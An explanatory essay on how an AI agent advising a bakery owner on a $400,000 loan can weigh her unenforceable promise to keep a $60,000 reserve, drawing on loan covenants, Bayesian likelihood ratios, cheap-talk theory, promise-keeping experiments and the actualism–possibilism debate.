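# How AI agents should treat promises and loan covenants they cannot enforce

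## Recommendations that depend on someone's later conduct

A lot of advice is sound only if somebody does something afterwards. For example, an accountant may approve a purchase provided the client sets money aside for tax. AI agents, programs that use a language model to answer questions and carry out tasks, also give such advice. They usually cannot see whether the person followed through, and they cannot enforce it. Lending is a good case to study because banks face this problem with every loan and have written down how they handle it.

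Suppose a bakery owner wants to open a second shop, and a bank offers to lend her $400,000. The bakery has $150,000 of cash flow a year, and interest and repayments on the loan (its debt service) would come to $100,000 a year. Its debt service coverage ratio, which is cash flow divided by debt service, would be 1.5. The loan agreement requires a ratio of at least 1.25, so the owner would be in breach if annual cash flow fell by more than $25,000, or one sixth. She would also promise to keep $60,000 in reserve for 36 months. She asks an AI agent whether to sign, and it recommends signing, provided she keeps the reserve.

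The required ratio is ordinary. Commerce Bank, a US lender, tells small businesses that most lenders want at least 1.2, because a ratio of 1.0 covers the payments but leaves nothing for a downturn. *Loan Documentation* (2005), a guide for small-business borrowers from the Minnesota Department of Employment and Economic Development, includes a sample clause that requires 1.1.

With cash flow between $100,000 and $125,000, the owner can pay every instalment on time and still be in breach. The ratio compares a year's cash flow with a year's payments, so money held in an account, such as the $60,000, can help her pay the bank but does not raise the ratio.

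### Conditions, promises, covenants and preconditions

The proviso in the agent's answer is a *condition*, meaning a future fact that a recommendation depends on and that someone's conduct will decide. That person or firm is the *promisor*, here the owner. A *promise* is what the promisor says she will do, and the condition is whether she does it. An agent can have the promise in writing and still know very little about whether she will keep it.

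A *covenant* is a borrower's promise in a loan contract to do, avoid or maintain something while the loan is outstanding. The coverage rule is a *maintenance covenant*, which the lender tests at regular intervals, usually every quarter. The Minnesota guide lists many other covenants, including promises to keep up insurance, take on no further debt and limit capital spending. Breaking a covenant or any other promise is a *breach*, and a lender's agreement to excuse a breach, with or without new terms, is a *waiver*.

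A *precondition* is something that the promisor must do and show before anyone acts. Loan agreements list these as "conditions precedent". The borrower must hand over items such as signed guarantees and insurance certificates before the lender releases the money. The word has much the same meaning in automated planning, the branch of computer science that works out sequences of actions. *Using Sub-Optimal Plan Detection to Identify Commitment Abandonment in Discrete Environments* (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, 2020) describes an action's preconditions as the facts that must hold in the current state before the action can go ahead.

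"Provided you hold the reserve" covers 36 months, and only the first can be checked on the day the owner signs. Because it is phrased like a precondition, she could easily consider it met that day. An account statement can confirm that $60,000 is in a separate account now, but not that it will stay there. Loan lawyers treat present facts and later conduct separately. According to the Minnesota Department of Employment and Economic Development, a borrower's "representations" should cover only facts as of the signing date, since nobody can know what will be true later, and lenders use covenants to cover what happens after that.

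Promises also differ in whether other people can observe, verify or enforce them. A promise is *observable* if a party can see whether the promisor kept it. The manager of the new shop can see whether the owner puts her best effort into it, as she promised, but could hardly prove it to an outsider. A promise is *verifiable* if a court or another third party can establish the facts, as an accountant can by recomputing the coverage ratio from the books. It is *enforceable* if someone can compel performance or penalise a breach, as the bank can by demanding the whole balance at once when the owner misses an instalment. *Losing Control?* (Griffin, Nini and Smith, 2023), a study of covenants at US public companies, describes financial covenants as "tripwires" that give the lender control rights when a verifiable ratio drops below the agreed level.

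The promise to keep the $60,000 reserve falls between these categories. It is verifiable, because monthly bank statements would prove whether the money is still there. But nobody is entitled to ask for the statements or able to act on what they show.

### Who promises whom

Researchers who study multi-agent systems (groups of programs that work together) write a commitment as C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent), which means the debtor commits to the creditor to bring about the consequent if the antecedent holds. The debtor is whoever has to keep the commitment, whether or not money is involved. The bakery's covenant becomes C(bakery, bank, the bank lends $400,000, coverage stays at 1.25 or above). Changing the debtor or creditor changes who is hurt by a breach and who can notice it.

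| Who promises whom | Example | Who bears the loss from a breach | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user promises herself | The owner will keep $60,000 in reserve | The owner | The owner alone |
| The user promises a lender | The bakery will keep coverage at 1.25 | The owner first, then the bank if the collateral falls short | The bank, from accounts that the bakery supplies |
| A counterparty promises the user | The landlord will have the new premises ready by March | The owner, less whatever she can recover from the landlord | The owner directly, the agent only through her |
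| The AI agent promises the user | The agent will look at the balance each month and warn her if it drops | The owner | The owner, if she notices that no check took place |

Someone who promises to keep money in reserve is making that promise to herself. She has a good motive to keep it, since she bears the loss if she breaks it, but she can also release herself at any time without telling anyone. Telling an AI agent about the promise changes little, because the agent loses nothing if the money is spent.

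The Minnesota guide reports that almost all small commercial loans require the principal owners to guarantee the debt personally, and lenders commonly take security over a guarantor's home. If the bakery breaches the covenant, its owner could therefore lose their house, a risk that an agent looking only at the company's accounts might overlook.

When the promise comes from the landlord, the agent has to consider both whether the landlord will keep it and whether the owner has reported it accurately. The owner can at least visit the site. If she has a contract, the agent should ask what its terms are for late delivery.

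When an agent itself promises to watch the reserve and the owner receives no warning, she cannot tell whether the reserve is intact or the agent never looked. She may also watch the balance less closely because she thinks the agent is watching it. An agent should not make this promise if it cannot open the account next month or cannot start a conversation with her.

### What a bank has and an adviser lacks

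The bank also relies on the owner's later conduct, with much more money at stake. It can do so because it keeps working on the loan after the signing. *Lending and Loan Portfolio Risk Management* (2026), a handbook for examiners at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, describes monitoring that lasts until the loan is paid off and includes tracking financial statements and covenant tests. Under the handbook's most conservative standard for commercial loans, the borrower regularly certifies compliance, the bank has a right to inspect the collateral, and covenants let the bank renegotiate before the credit deteriorates. If the loan goes wrong anyway, the bank draws up a revised plan for getting repaid, called a workout plan, and updates it as things change. The OCC notes that this takes a good deal of judgment and depends on the relationship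 between bank and borrower.

According to the Minnesota guide, lenders do not necessarily check compliance from day to day. They require the borrower to calculate the ratios, certify them and report trouble promptly (within three business days, in the guide's sample clause). Between one set of accounts and the next, even the borrower may not be sure whether she is in compliance. The bank's advantage over an adviser therefore comes less from monitoring the borrower than from the claim she knows it has on the collateral.

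An AI agent typically can't see the account once the conversation ends. It has no legal claim and, perhaps most importantly, often no continuing relationship in which the subject would come up again. Griffin and colleagues report that after a breach, lenders typically look more closely at the borrower and then excuse the breach for a fixed period, sometimes asking for new terms in return, rather than calling in the loan. This is routine, since around 5 percent of US public companies reported a breach each year from 2012 to 2019. A bank can lend on a doubtful promise because it will get another chance to decide. Since the agent advises only once, its first recommendation has to cover what the bank would do when it reviewed the loan again.

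These limits of the technology are not fixed. Pereira and colleagues built a method for creditors to detect that a debtor has abandoned a commitment. The program estimates at each step whether the debtor's action brings the promised goal closer, and counts the steps that do not. Once the count passes a threshold, it treats the commitment as abandoned. If a delivery truck drives away from its destination, for example, the program can detect this long before the deadline. In tests on standard planning problems, the method caught nearly every case of abandonment. But it assumes that the observer sees every action the debtor takes. An agent with standing permission to read the bakery's account would partly meet that condition, while one that has only a conversation to go on would fall far short of it.

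### Advising and acting

If an agent only recommends a loan, the owner still has to sign for it, and she may reconsider before she does. Some agents have authority to accept the terms, sign electronically or move the money for her. When an agent does this, its estimate of whether she will keep the promise is the last one anyone makes before the loan is binding.

An agent that can act also has options that an adviser lacks. It can decline to draw the loan until $60,000 is in a separate account, which makes keeping the promise at the start a condition of borrowing. If the loan is paid out in instalments, the agent can draw the first and check the balance again before drawing the second.

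The risk to other people also grows. At closing, the borrower signs a certificate that all the representations in the agreement are true, and may have to certify compliance again later. An agent that fills in these forms gives the bank facts that it knows only from the owner. If the agent is wrong about the reserve in a chat, the owner loses money, but if it is wrong about the bakery's finances in a certificate, the bank is misled. The error can also be a breach in itself, because one common covenant requires the borrower to ensure that nothing it submits to the lender contains an untrue statement of a material fact.

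### Inability and unwillingness

Suppose a supermarket opens across the street and the bakery's cash flow falls by a fifth, to $120,000. Coverage falls to 1.2, which puts the bakery in breach even though the owner has done nothing wrong. Now suppose instead that trade is fine, but in the eighth month she chooses to spend $35,000 of the reserve on a delivery van, breaking a promise she could have kept.

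The Minnesota guide similarly distinguishes between types of covenant. A borrower normally controls whether it takes on new debt or stays in good legal standing. It has less control over financial covenants, because it can comply with everything else and still have a bad year for reasons such as the state of the industry.

The two causes call for different remedies. The prospect of a penalty might have deterred the owner from getting the van, but it would have done nothing about the supermarket, and calling in the loan when a business is already short of cash is likely to make things worse. A smaller loan, a lower required ratio or a larger cushion would help more with a problem like the supermarket. Asking the owner whether she means to comply therefore addresses only part of the risk, because she may sincerely intend to keep coverage above 1.25 and still fall below it if the price of flour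 rises.

Sometimes a broken promise has more than one cause. In a bad January the takings do not cover the wages, so the owner pays the staff out of the reserve. She could have kept the full $60,000 by leaving them unpaid, so strictly she was able to keep her promise, but few people would blame her for breaking it. The fault lies mostly in the terms of the promise, which required her to keep an emergency reserve but did not allow her to use it in an emergency.

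### The last taxi

The economist Charles Goodhart illustrated this with a story in *Liquidity Risk Management* (2007), when he was writing about banks' cash reserves during that year's credit crisis. A tired traveller reaches a railway station late at night and is delighted to find a taxi. The driver turns him down because local bylaws require one taxi to be at the station at all times. Goodhart concluded, "Required liquidity is not true, usable liquidity." The story circulates in several forms, and some people credit it to Milton Friedman. *Like Taxi Drivers Disappearing in the Rain?* (Tallman, 2026) sets it at a London airport on a wet night, where the driver may leave once the next cab arrives, but no other cab comes.

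Banks seem to behave like the driver. *The Last Taxi* (Darst, Gurrieri and colleagues, 2026) studies March 2020, when companies rushed to draw on their credit lines. US rules require large banks to hold liquid assets in proportion to the net cash they could lose over 30 days of stress. Banks with a large buffer above their required minimum supplied 10.5 percent more credit to firms with big unused credit lines than other banks did. In a regression that included both the buffer and the total liquidity ratio, only the buffer made a difference. Tallman describes a similar pattern in research by Mark Carlson and Kilian Rieder on New York banks between 1888 and 1912. Clearing-house members held about 27 percent in reserve against a required 25, and those closest to the minimum drew on their reserves less. The exception was banks with a lot of interbank business, which probably had other ways to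 raise cash.

A bakery's reserve is useful because it can pay bills. Darst and colleagues recount some economists' argument that a reserve can work without ever being spent, because depositors who can count on it have no reason to start a run. That argument is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to a bakery, which has no depositors.

If the bakery's cash flow halves to $75,000, it falls $25,000 a year short of its debt service, and the $60,000 reserve can cover that gap for more than two years. The bakery would be in breach of its covenant throughout, so this works only if the bank is willing to wait. An owner who took "hold the reserve for 36 months" literally would miss a payment while still holding the $60,000.

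So the condition has to say when the bakery's owner may spend her savings and what happens after the first withdrawal. It might allow her to pay loan instalments and wages in a month when takings do not cover them, but never to buy a van. Goodhart argued that any required minimum needs sanctions that get tougher the further a bank falls below it, because a bare minimum encourages both lenient regulation and credit crunches. Nobody can impose sanctions on the owner over her own savings, but she can take graduated steps herself. At $45,000 she stops taking money out of the business beyond her salary, and at $30,000 she rings the bank, before the next covenant test. Each of these amounts is a *tripwire*, a measurable threshold whose crossing triggers a review or a change of plan, and she can check it by looking at her balance.

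## What a promise is worth as evidence

The bakery owner tells the agent that she will leave the $60,000 alone for 36 months. The agent already had a rough estimate of how likely that was. Her promise should change the estimate only if owners who keep their reserves make such promises more often than owners who spend them. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief given new evidence, gives the size of the change.

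Suppose that 60 of 100 owners like her would hold the reserve and 40 would spend it. Suppose also that, when an adviser asks for a promise, 95 percent of those who would hold it and 80 percent of those who would spend it give one. Then 57 of the 89 promises, or 64 percent, would be kept. Her promise therefore raises the *compliance probability*, the probability that the condition is met when it matters, from 60 percent to 64 percent.

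Now suppose she opened a separate account last month and put the money in it before anyone asked. If 60 percent of keepers do this and 10 percent of spenders do, the accounts belong to 36 keepers and 4 spenders, so the probability that she will comply rises to 90 percent.

The sum is quicker with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (share of keepers who show the evidence ÷ share of spenders who show it)

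Statisticians call the fraction in brackets the *likelihood ratio*. The owner starts with odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. The ratio for the promise is 95 ÷ 80, about 1.19, which raises the odds to 1.78, a probability of 64 percent. The ratio for the account is 60 ÷ 10, or 6, which raises the odds to 9, a probability of 90 percent. Fewer keepers open an account than make a promise, but the account is much better evidence because so few spenders open one.

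The agent would learn more from a refusal than from a promise. Only 3 keepers and 8 spenders decline to promise, so an owner who declines has a 27 percent chance of complying. This is a good reason to ask, even though 89 owners in 100 will say yes.

The rule is easy to misuse in a long conversation. If the owner repeats her promise three times and the agent multiplies by 1.19 each time, it will reach 72 percent without learning anything new. The agent would make a similar mistake by counting the promise at full weight on top of the account. Almost any owner who has already funded an account will also promise to leave it alone, so once the agent knows about the account, the promise adds very little evidence.

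### Cheap talk and costly signals

Suppose the agent says it will recommend the loan only if the owner promises to comply. Any owner who wants the loan then has a reason to promise, whether or not she means it. If all 100 owners promise, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the probability of compliance stays at 60 percent.

Statements like this bind nobody, and the speaker gives up nothing by making them. Economists call them *cheap talk*. Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that such statements can still be informative, depending on what the speaker wants the listener to believe. In their example, a company called Rayco is deciding whether to give Sally a demanding job or an easy one, and doesn't know whether her ability is high or low. If she would be bored in the easy job with high ability and miserable in the demanding job with low ability, she tells the truth, and Rayco can believe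 her. But if she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, because it pays better, she will claim high ability either way, and Rayco learns nothing.

If the bakery owner is still deciding and wants to know whether the loan is safe for her, misleading the agent would only get her worse advice. If she has already decided and wants a favourable answer to show her husband or business partner, she has a reason to mislead it, like the Sally who wants the better-paid job. Farrell and Rabin suggest that listeners start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. An agent can do the same, and it can also ask the owner what she plans to do with its answer.

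In a middle case, the speaker wants the listener to be slightly too optimistic. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that the speaker then reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Suppose the amount left in the reserve after three years is equally likely to be anything from nothing to $60,000, and the owner knows the figure. She wants the agent to believe it is $6,000 higher than it is, because that would get her a slightly larger loan. If the agent asks for an exact figure and believes it, she adds $6,000, and if the agent learns to deduct $6,000, she adds $12,000.

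The agent does better with a vaguer question. It asks only whether she will have more or less than $18,000, and assumes the midpoint of whichever range she picks, $9,000 or $39,000. An owner who will have $12,000 left wants the agent to believe $18,000. That is closer to $9,000 than to $39,000, so she honestly picks the low range. An owner with exactly $18,000 wants the agent to believe $24,000, which is halfway between the two midpoints, so she doesn't mind which range she picks. Owners with less than she has prefer the low range, and those with more prefer the high one. In general, if the amounts run from 0 to 1 and the speaker wants to exaggerate by *b*, the dividing line is ½ − 2*b*. Once *b* reaches a quarter, here $15,000, there is no room left for a low range and talk becomes useless.

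Statements about plans raise a further problem, because the speaker can change her mind. Farrell and Rabin therefore apply two tests. A statement is *self-signalling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. It is *self-committing* if being believed gives her a reason to carry it out. "I'm off to Eatery 2", from someone who wants to have dinner with a friend, passes both tests. The landlord's promise to have the new premises ready by March fails the first, since he would like the owner to sign the lease even if his builders are running late. The owner's promise about her reserve fails the second, because in the eighth month the delivery van will be just as attractive to her whether or not an AI agent believed that she wouldn't buy it.

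Experiments confirm that shared interests matter. *Broken Promises* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2008) describes an earlier study in which one player could send the other a standard message before a game. In the stag hunt, where two hunters do best by hunting stag together but one who hunts stag alone fails, 94 percent of those who said they would hunt stag did so, compared with 35 percent when nobody could send messages. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by cheating whatever the other does, only 10 percent of those who said they would cooperate did.

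A *costly signal* works differently. Farrell and Rabin credit the economist Michael Spence, writing in the 1970s, with the idea that people can reveal what they know by doing something burdensome. An able worker might take a difficult course that a less able one would not think worth taking. The action has to be more of a burden for the wrong sort of person than for the right sort. A separate account meets this condition, at least mildly. A keeper gives up almost nothing by using one, because she was going to leave the money alone anyway, while a spender gives up the convenience of having $60,000 in her current account. A penalty for early withdrawal would widen the gap.

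But an account also loses some of its value as evidence when the agent demands it. If 90 percent of keepers and 70 percent of spenders would open one to get a favourable recommendation, the likelihood ratio drops from 6 to about 1.3, and the probability of compliance is 66 percent instead of 90. The demand still weeds out owners who never had the $60,000, but an account opened on demand is hardly better than a promise as evidence about the next three years.

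### Whether promises change what people do

So far we have treated the promise only as evidence of what the owner would have done anyway, but giving it might also make her more likely to keep it. In standard theory it shouldn't if she is selfish and nobody can penalise her, but laboratory experiments show that it often does.

In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) ran a game with students at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Player A could stop, which gave both players $5, or trust player B. If A trusted B, B could either take $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die, which paid A $12 unless it came up one. If A got nothing, A could not tell whether B had taken the $14 or rolled a one, much as an adviser can't tell what happened to a reserve.

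Without messages, 44 percent of B players chose to roll. When B could first write A a note, 67 percent did. In a second version, where A and B got $7 each if A stopped at once, allowing notes from B raised the figure from 25 percent to 49. Notes from A to B made no difference. Across both versions, 79 percent of the B players who promised to roll did so, against 33 percent of those who could have promised and didn't. This 46-point gap overstates the influence of the promise, because people who already meant to roll were presumably more likely to promise. The rise of roughly 23 points when B could send a note is a better measure of the effect of being able to promise.

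*Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports a rerun under a double-blind procedure, designed to rule out the possibility that the students behaved well because a researcher would see their choices. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the originals.

Charness and Dufwenberg explain the effect by guilt. In their model, B feels bad in proportion to how far he thinks he is letting A down. Rolling costs B $4, and A expects to gain $10 on average if B rolls. If B thinks A is confident to degree *t* (between 0 and 1) that he will roll, his guilt from cheating is *g* × 10 × *t*, where *g* is his sensitivity to guilt. He rolls if this exceeds 4. A B player with a sensitivity of 0.6 will cheat if he thinks A is 50 percent confident, and roll if he thinks A is 70 percent confident. A promise can therefore lead B to roll by making him think A is more confident. Consistent with this,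 B players who rolled gave higher guesses of A players' confidence than those who cheated. In the $5 version with notes, the average guesses were 73 and 45 percent.

In *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, Vanberg (2008) objected that the same pattern would appear if people simply disliked breaking their word. A promise and the hopes it raises normally come together, so he ran an experiment to separate them. In Jena, 192 students chatted in pairs, and most promised to roll if chance gave them the decision. Vanberg then gave half of the deciders a new partner. These deciders knew about the switch and could read what someone else had promised the new partner, but the new partner didn't know about the switch. The new partner's hopes were therefore about as high as the old one's, and the deciders realised this.

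Of the deciders who had made a promise, 73 percent rolled for the person they had promised, but only 54 percent rolled for a stranger who had received the same promise from somebody else. When the stranger had received no promise, the figure was 52 percent. If guilt over disappointed hopes were the whole explanation, the switch from the promised person to a stranger with the same promise should have made no difference. Vanberg concluded that people want to keep their own word to the person they gave it to, and that another person's promise does not influence them.

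This is strong evidence that guilt is not the only motive, though it may still be one of several. Charness and Dufwenberg accepted in 2008 that their theory and an aversion to lying each describe part of the truth. *Promises, expectations, and social cooperation* (Mischkowski, Stone and Stremitzer, 2019) found three motives, including a sense of duty that people feel whether or not the other person expects them to perform.

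Neither account gives an AI agent much reason to rely on the owner's promise about her reserve. The reserve is her own money, so she disappoints nobody by spending it, and people probably don't feel they owe a chatbot their word. The results might apply better to a promise she made to a business partner whose savings are also at stake. A promise she makes only to herself looks even weaker than one she makes to the agent. *The Effects of Non-Binding Promises on Sequential Cooperation* (Casal, Mittone and Ploner, 2026) cites a 2019 study by Schwartz, Spires and Young in which commitments that people did not share with anyone else did not reliably raise cooperation.

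### Promises on request

In the 2006 experiment, the B players had to come up with the idea of making a promise themselves. An agent that asks "Will you hold the reserve?" gets a prompted promise instead. *Promises and cooperation* (Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven, 2010) compared the two kinds on a television game show where pairs of contestants played a prisoner's dilemma for high stakes. Forty percent of players volunteered a promise to cooperate, and they were 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate than players who did not volunteer one. Promises made in answer to the presenter's question did not predict whether the player would cooperate.

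A request for a promise might work better coming from the person who will rely on the promise than from a presenter with no stake in the answer. Ismayilov and Potters (2017), in *Elicited vs. voluntary promises*, tested this by letting player A write to player B first in the die game. Most A players asked for a promise or urged B to roll, and 95 percent of the B players they asked then promised. Half of them kept the promise, the same rate as for volunteered promises.

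The A players gave these answers far too much weight. After a promise they had asked for, 86 percent trusted B, compared with 67 percent after a volunteered promise in the sessions where A could not write. On average, they put their chance of winning the €12 at 63 percent. The true chance was about 42 percent, because only half of the B players rolled and the die failed one time in six. Ismayilov and Potters point out that trusting people may be more inclined to ask. Even so, an agent that asks for a promise and then cites the answer as a reason for its recommendation makes the same mistake.

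The wording of a promise also matters. In their 2008 experiment, Charness and Dufwenberg gave each B player a blank sheet and one reading "I promise to choose Roll", and let them hand either one to an A player. Of the 48 B players, 41 handed over the promise, and 61 percent of those kept it. A players who received it were no more willing to trust than A players in the sessions without messages. An owner who ticks a box marked "I will maintain the reserve" has done about as much as a B player who handed over the printed promise.

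Casal and colleagues recently ran a much larger test, with 3,003 people in the United States. Five players in a chain each chose between passing, which kept the game going, and taking a larger share for themselves, which ended it. One group could send no messages. In the other three, players from the second position onwards could message the player before them, promising either to pass or to take. One of these groups had to send a promise, another could stay silent, and the third could stay silent or pay a fee to send a promise. People who promised to pass kept their promise at almost the same rate in all three groups, 78 percent when a promise was compulsory, 81 percent when it was voluntary and 82 percent when it cost money.

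The three kinds of promise are not equally good evidence. The share of promises kept depends partly on how many people would have cooperated anyway. The likelihood ratio removes that effect by dividing the rate at which cooperators promised by the rate at which the others did. The table gives the ratios calculated from each study's counts and shows how each would change the bakery owner's 60 percent.

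| Experiment | Kind of promise | Cooperators who promised | Others who promised | Likelihood ratio | 60% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ismayilov and Potters | Player A asked for it | 97% | 94% | 1.0 | 61% |
| Charness and Dufwenberg (2008) | Ready-made sheet | 89% | 80% | 1.1 | 63% |
| Vanberg | Free chat, same partner | 85% | 69% | 1.2 | 65% |
| Casal and colleagues | Compulsory choice of message | 93% | 59% | 1.6 | 70% |
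| Casal and colleagues | Voluntary | 79% | 34% | 2.4 | 78% |
| Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) | Player's own note | 73% | 26% | 2.9 | 81% |
| Casal and colleagues | Voluntary, for a fee | 37% | 11% | 3.3 | 83% |

The first two ratios are rough, since only 3 of the players whom Ismayilov and Potters counted as asked, and 7 of those with a ready-made sheet, did not promise. But the order of the ratios makes sense, because the listener learns less from a promise when it is easy to make and awkward to withhold. The 1.19 in the bakery example falls among the ratios for promises that people made on request or in a setting where almost everyone made one.

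What silence reveals also depends on whether a promise costs money. Among people who sent no message, 39 percent passed when promising was free and 52 percent when it cost money, because many cooperative people had kept quiet to save the fee. If the owner doesn't mention a reserve that nobody has asked about, the agent shouldn't hold it against her.

Compulsory promises did raise the overall rate of passing from 61 percent to 69, while voluntary and paid ones made no significant difference. Casal and colleagues think people who had to take a position then wanted to live up to it. The smaller experiments found no significant gain from promises on request or from ready-made ones, but with only about a hundred B players each, they could easily have missed a gain of eight points. So it may be worth asking the owner to promise for the small push it gives her, but the agent should not treat her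 answer as much of a reason to believe her.

### Honest plans that fail

Most of the theory above concerns people who know what they will do and may lie about it. An owner planning three years ahead is more likely to be sincere but mistaken about what they will do.

McDermott (2016) reports an average correlation of 0.53 between what people intend and what they do, across many kinds of behaviour, so differences in intention account for about 28 percent of the differences in behaviour. That is a fairly strong link by the standards of psychology, but it is partly misleading, because whatever makes a person intend something, such as habit or a comfortable income, may also make her do it.

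To find out how much intentions affect behaviour, researchers have to change people's intentions and measure what they then do. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) combines the results of 47 experiments that strengthened one group's intentions and compared that group with a control group. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour changed by 0.36. If both measures follow a bell curve, the typical person in the treated groups scored higher than about 75 percent of the control group on intention, but higher than only about 64 percent on behaviour.

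An agent that persuades the owner to be more determined should therefore expect her conduct to improve much less than her determination. *The Intention-Behavior Gap*, a later review, makes the broader point that how well a factor predicts behaviour does not show how much behaviour will change when someone alters that factor.

*Implementation intentions* (Prestwich et al., 2015) describes a simple method that the psychologists Orbell and Sheeran introduced in 1998 for laying out such data. The method sorts people into four groups by whether they intended to act and whether they acted. With promises in place of intentions, 57 of the 100 bakery owners promised and held the reserve, 32 promised and spent it, 3 held it without promising, and 8 did neither. Reports on stated plans often give only the share of planners who followed through, here 57 of 89. Without the two groups of owners who didn't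 promise, an agent can't work out whether promising made any difference to the odds of holding the reserve.

### Choosing a reference class

All the bakery calculations started from 60 percent, and that number affected the answer far more than the promise did. It has to come from a *reference class*, a group of past cases similar enough to the present one that their record can serve as a first estimate.

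The students in the laboratory experiments are a poor guide to whether the owner will keep her promise. They kept or broke their promises once, within the hour, with a few dollars at stake, whereas she has to leave the money alone every month for three years. If she has a 98 percent chance of doing so in any one month, and the months are independent, her chance of doing so in all 36 is about 48 percent.

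People who take out a loan to clear their credit cards, and promise not to run the balances up again, resemble her more closely. They too have to leave easily available money unspent for years, with nobody watching. An agent that advises on such loans needs to know what borrowers owe on their cards two or three years later, because the loan itself brings the balances down at first. Household emergency savings are another possible comparison, but a survey of people who have such savings today leaves out everyone who has already spent theirs. The agent needs data on a group that researchers followed from the day the savings began.

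The reference class also has to match the circumstances in which the condition matters. Suppose a quarter of owners go through a serious slump within three years. If 30 percent of them still had their reserve when the slump hit, and 70 percent of the other owners still have theirs after three years, the average is 60 percent. But the owner is relying on her reserve for a slump, so the right figure for her is 30 percent. For the same reason, the agent should be wary of the well-documented finding that 5 percent of US public companies report a covenant breach each year, because it describes large firms, a single year and a different kind of promise.

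The more closely past cases match the one at hand, the fewer there usually are. Suppose the agent finds a broad class of small businesses in which 60 percent held their reserves, and just four bakeries that had opened a second shop, one of which held its reserves. Four bakeries are too few to justify dropping the estimate to 25 percent, but they are the best comparison available, so the agent shouldn't ignore them. A common compromise is to treat the broad rate as a set number of cases. If the agent counts it as ten, it has six successes out of ten from the broad class and one out of four from the bakeries, which makes seven out of fourteen, or 50 percent. The choice of ten is a judgment about how different bakeries are from other small businesses, and the agent should be ready to say so.

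The owner's history may be better evidence than any of these. Her savings statements for the past three years would show whether she has left a large balance alone before, and what she spent it on if she hasn't. She did not produce that record to impress the agent, so it avoids most of the problems with promises made on request. But if she shows only the good year, the agent again has to ask why she chose it.

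When no single starting figure fits, the agent can work with a range and see how the evidence changes both ends. Suppose it can only place the starting figure between 30 and 80 percent. After a promise with a likelihood ratio of 1.19, the range runs from 34 to 83 percent, so the agent is about as unsure as before. If she had opened and funded the account unprompted, with a ratio of 6, the range would run from 72 to 96 percent.

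Whether that is good enough depends on the *break-even probability*, the compliance probability at which signing and not signing are equally good for her. If it is 70 percent, the account is enough to decide whether to sign, whichever starting figure is right. With only the promise, the decision still depends on the starting figure, and the agent would do better to look at her bank statements than to ask her again.

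## Whether to advise on what people can do or on what they will do

Suppose the AI agent has seen the bakery owner's bank statements and is fairly sure she will spend the reserve. She is able to leave the money alone, and if she did, the second shop would make her better off. The agent could base its advice on what she can do or on what it expects her to do. Philosophers have argued about this choice since the 1970s, mostly using the example of a professor who doesn't finish tasks.

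### Professor Procrastinate

A graduate student about to give a job talk asks Professor Procrastinate to review the paper first. If he agrees and writes the review, the student will get a first-rate job offer. If he declines, the student will get mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate offer. If he agrees and never writes the review, the student will get no offer. The professor is able to write the review, but he won't write it if he agrees to.

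This version comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), which credits the original to a 1978 essay by Holly Smith. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter made the professor famous in 1986. In such cases, according to PhilPapers' *Actualism and possibilism in ethics*, someone could do a thing well, do it badly or not do it. Doing it well would be best and doing it badly worst, but if she did it, she would do it badly. The owner's choice fits this pattern if we suppose the following results.

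| The professor | The owner | Her result, compared with not expanding |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees and writes the review | Expands and holds the reserve | Gains $30,000 |
| Declines | Does not expand | No change |
| Agrees and does not write it | Expands and spends the reserve | Loses $70,000 |

The pattern covers only cases where someone could do something but is unwilling to. If a new supermarket were going to drain the reserve whatever she did, neither side in the debate would tell her to expand.

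### The two arguments

*Possibilism* is the view that people should take whatever step belongs to the best course of action they could follow over the rest of their lives. The argument for expanding runs:

1. The owner ought to do whatever is part of the best course she can follow.
2. She can expand and hold the reserve.
3. No other course open to her is as good.
4. Expanding is part of that course.
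5. So she ought to expand.

*Actualism* is the view that people should compare what would really happen after each step, including what they themselves would do next. It leads to the opposite advice:

1. The owner ought to take the step that would in fact turn out better than any alternative.
2. If she expanded, she would spend the reserve and lose $70,000.
3. If she did not expand, she would lose nothing.
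4. So she ought not to expand.

Actualists and possibilists can agree on all the facts, including that she can hold the reserve and that she won't. They disagree about whether a prediction of her own free choices should affect what she ought to do now.

An agent has only a probability of what she would do, though philosophers usually write as if there were a definite fact about it. An actualist can use that probability to average the outcomes. If *p* is the probability that she holds the reserve, expanding is worth *p* × $30,000 − (1 − *p*) × $70,000 on average, which is zero when *p* is 70 percent. At 64 percent, the estimate after her promise, expanding would lose her $6,000 on average. At 90 percent, the estimate if she had opened a separate account unprompted, she would gain $20,000. A simple possibilist would tell her to expand in both cases, and even at 5 percent.

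### Excuses and disasters

That indifference to the odds is the main objection to possibilism. The first step of the best plan may also be the first step of the worst one, and possibilists recommend it however bad the likely result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Christopher Woodard about a man who is afraid of flying. It would be best for him to buy a plane ticket and board the plane, but if he bought one, he would stay at home. It is hard to believe that he should buy the ticket. His case is more like the bakery's than the professor's is, because he mainly harms himself. Michael Zimmerman, a possibilist, replies that boarding is within the man's control, so he ought to buy the ticket and use it. This is consistent, but an adviser who acted on it would often tell people to buy tickets they would not use.

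Actualism has the opposite fault. It seems to excuse people because of their own failings. In an extreme example, a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. He could easily kill nobody on either day, yet under actualism he ought to kill one today. In a milder example, if the bakery owner had promised her staff jobs at the second shop, "I would only have spent the reserve" would be a poor excuse for not opening it.

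*Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes Jackson and Pargetter's answer. They held that Procrastinate ought to say no, and also that he ought to say yes and then write the review. He cannot do both, but he can still avoid doing anything wrong by saying yes and writing it. It would then be false that he wouldn't write the review, so he would have had no obligation to say no. In the same way, the owner who turns down the loan because she would spend the reserve has still fallen short, since she could have expanded and kept the reserve.

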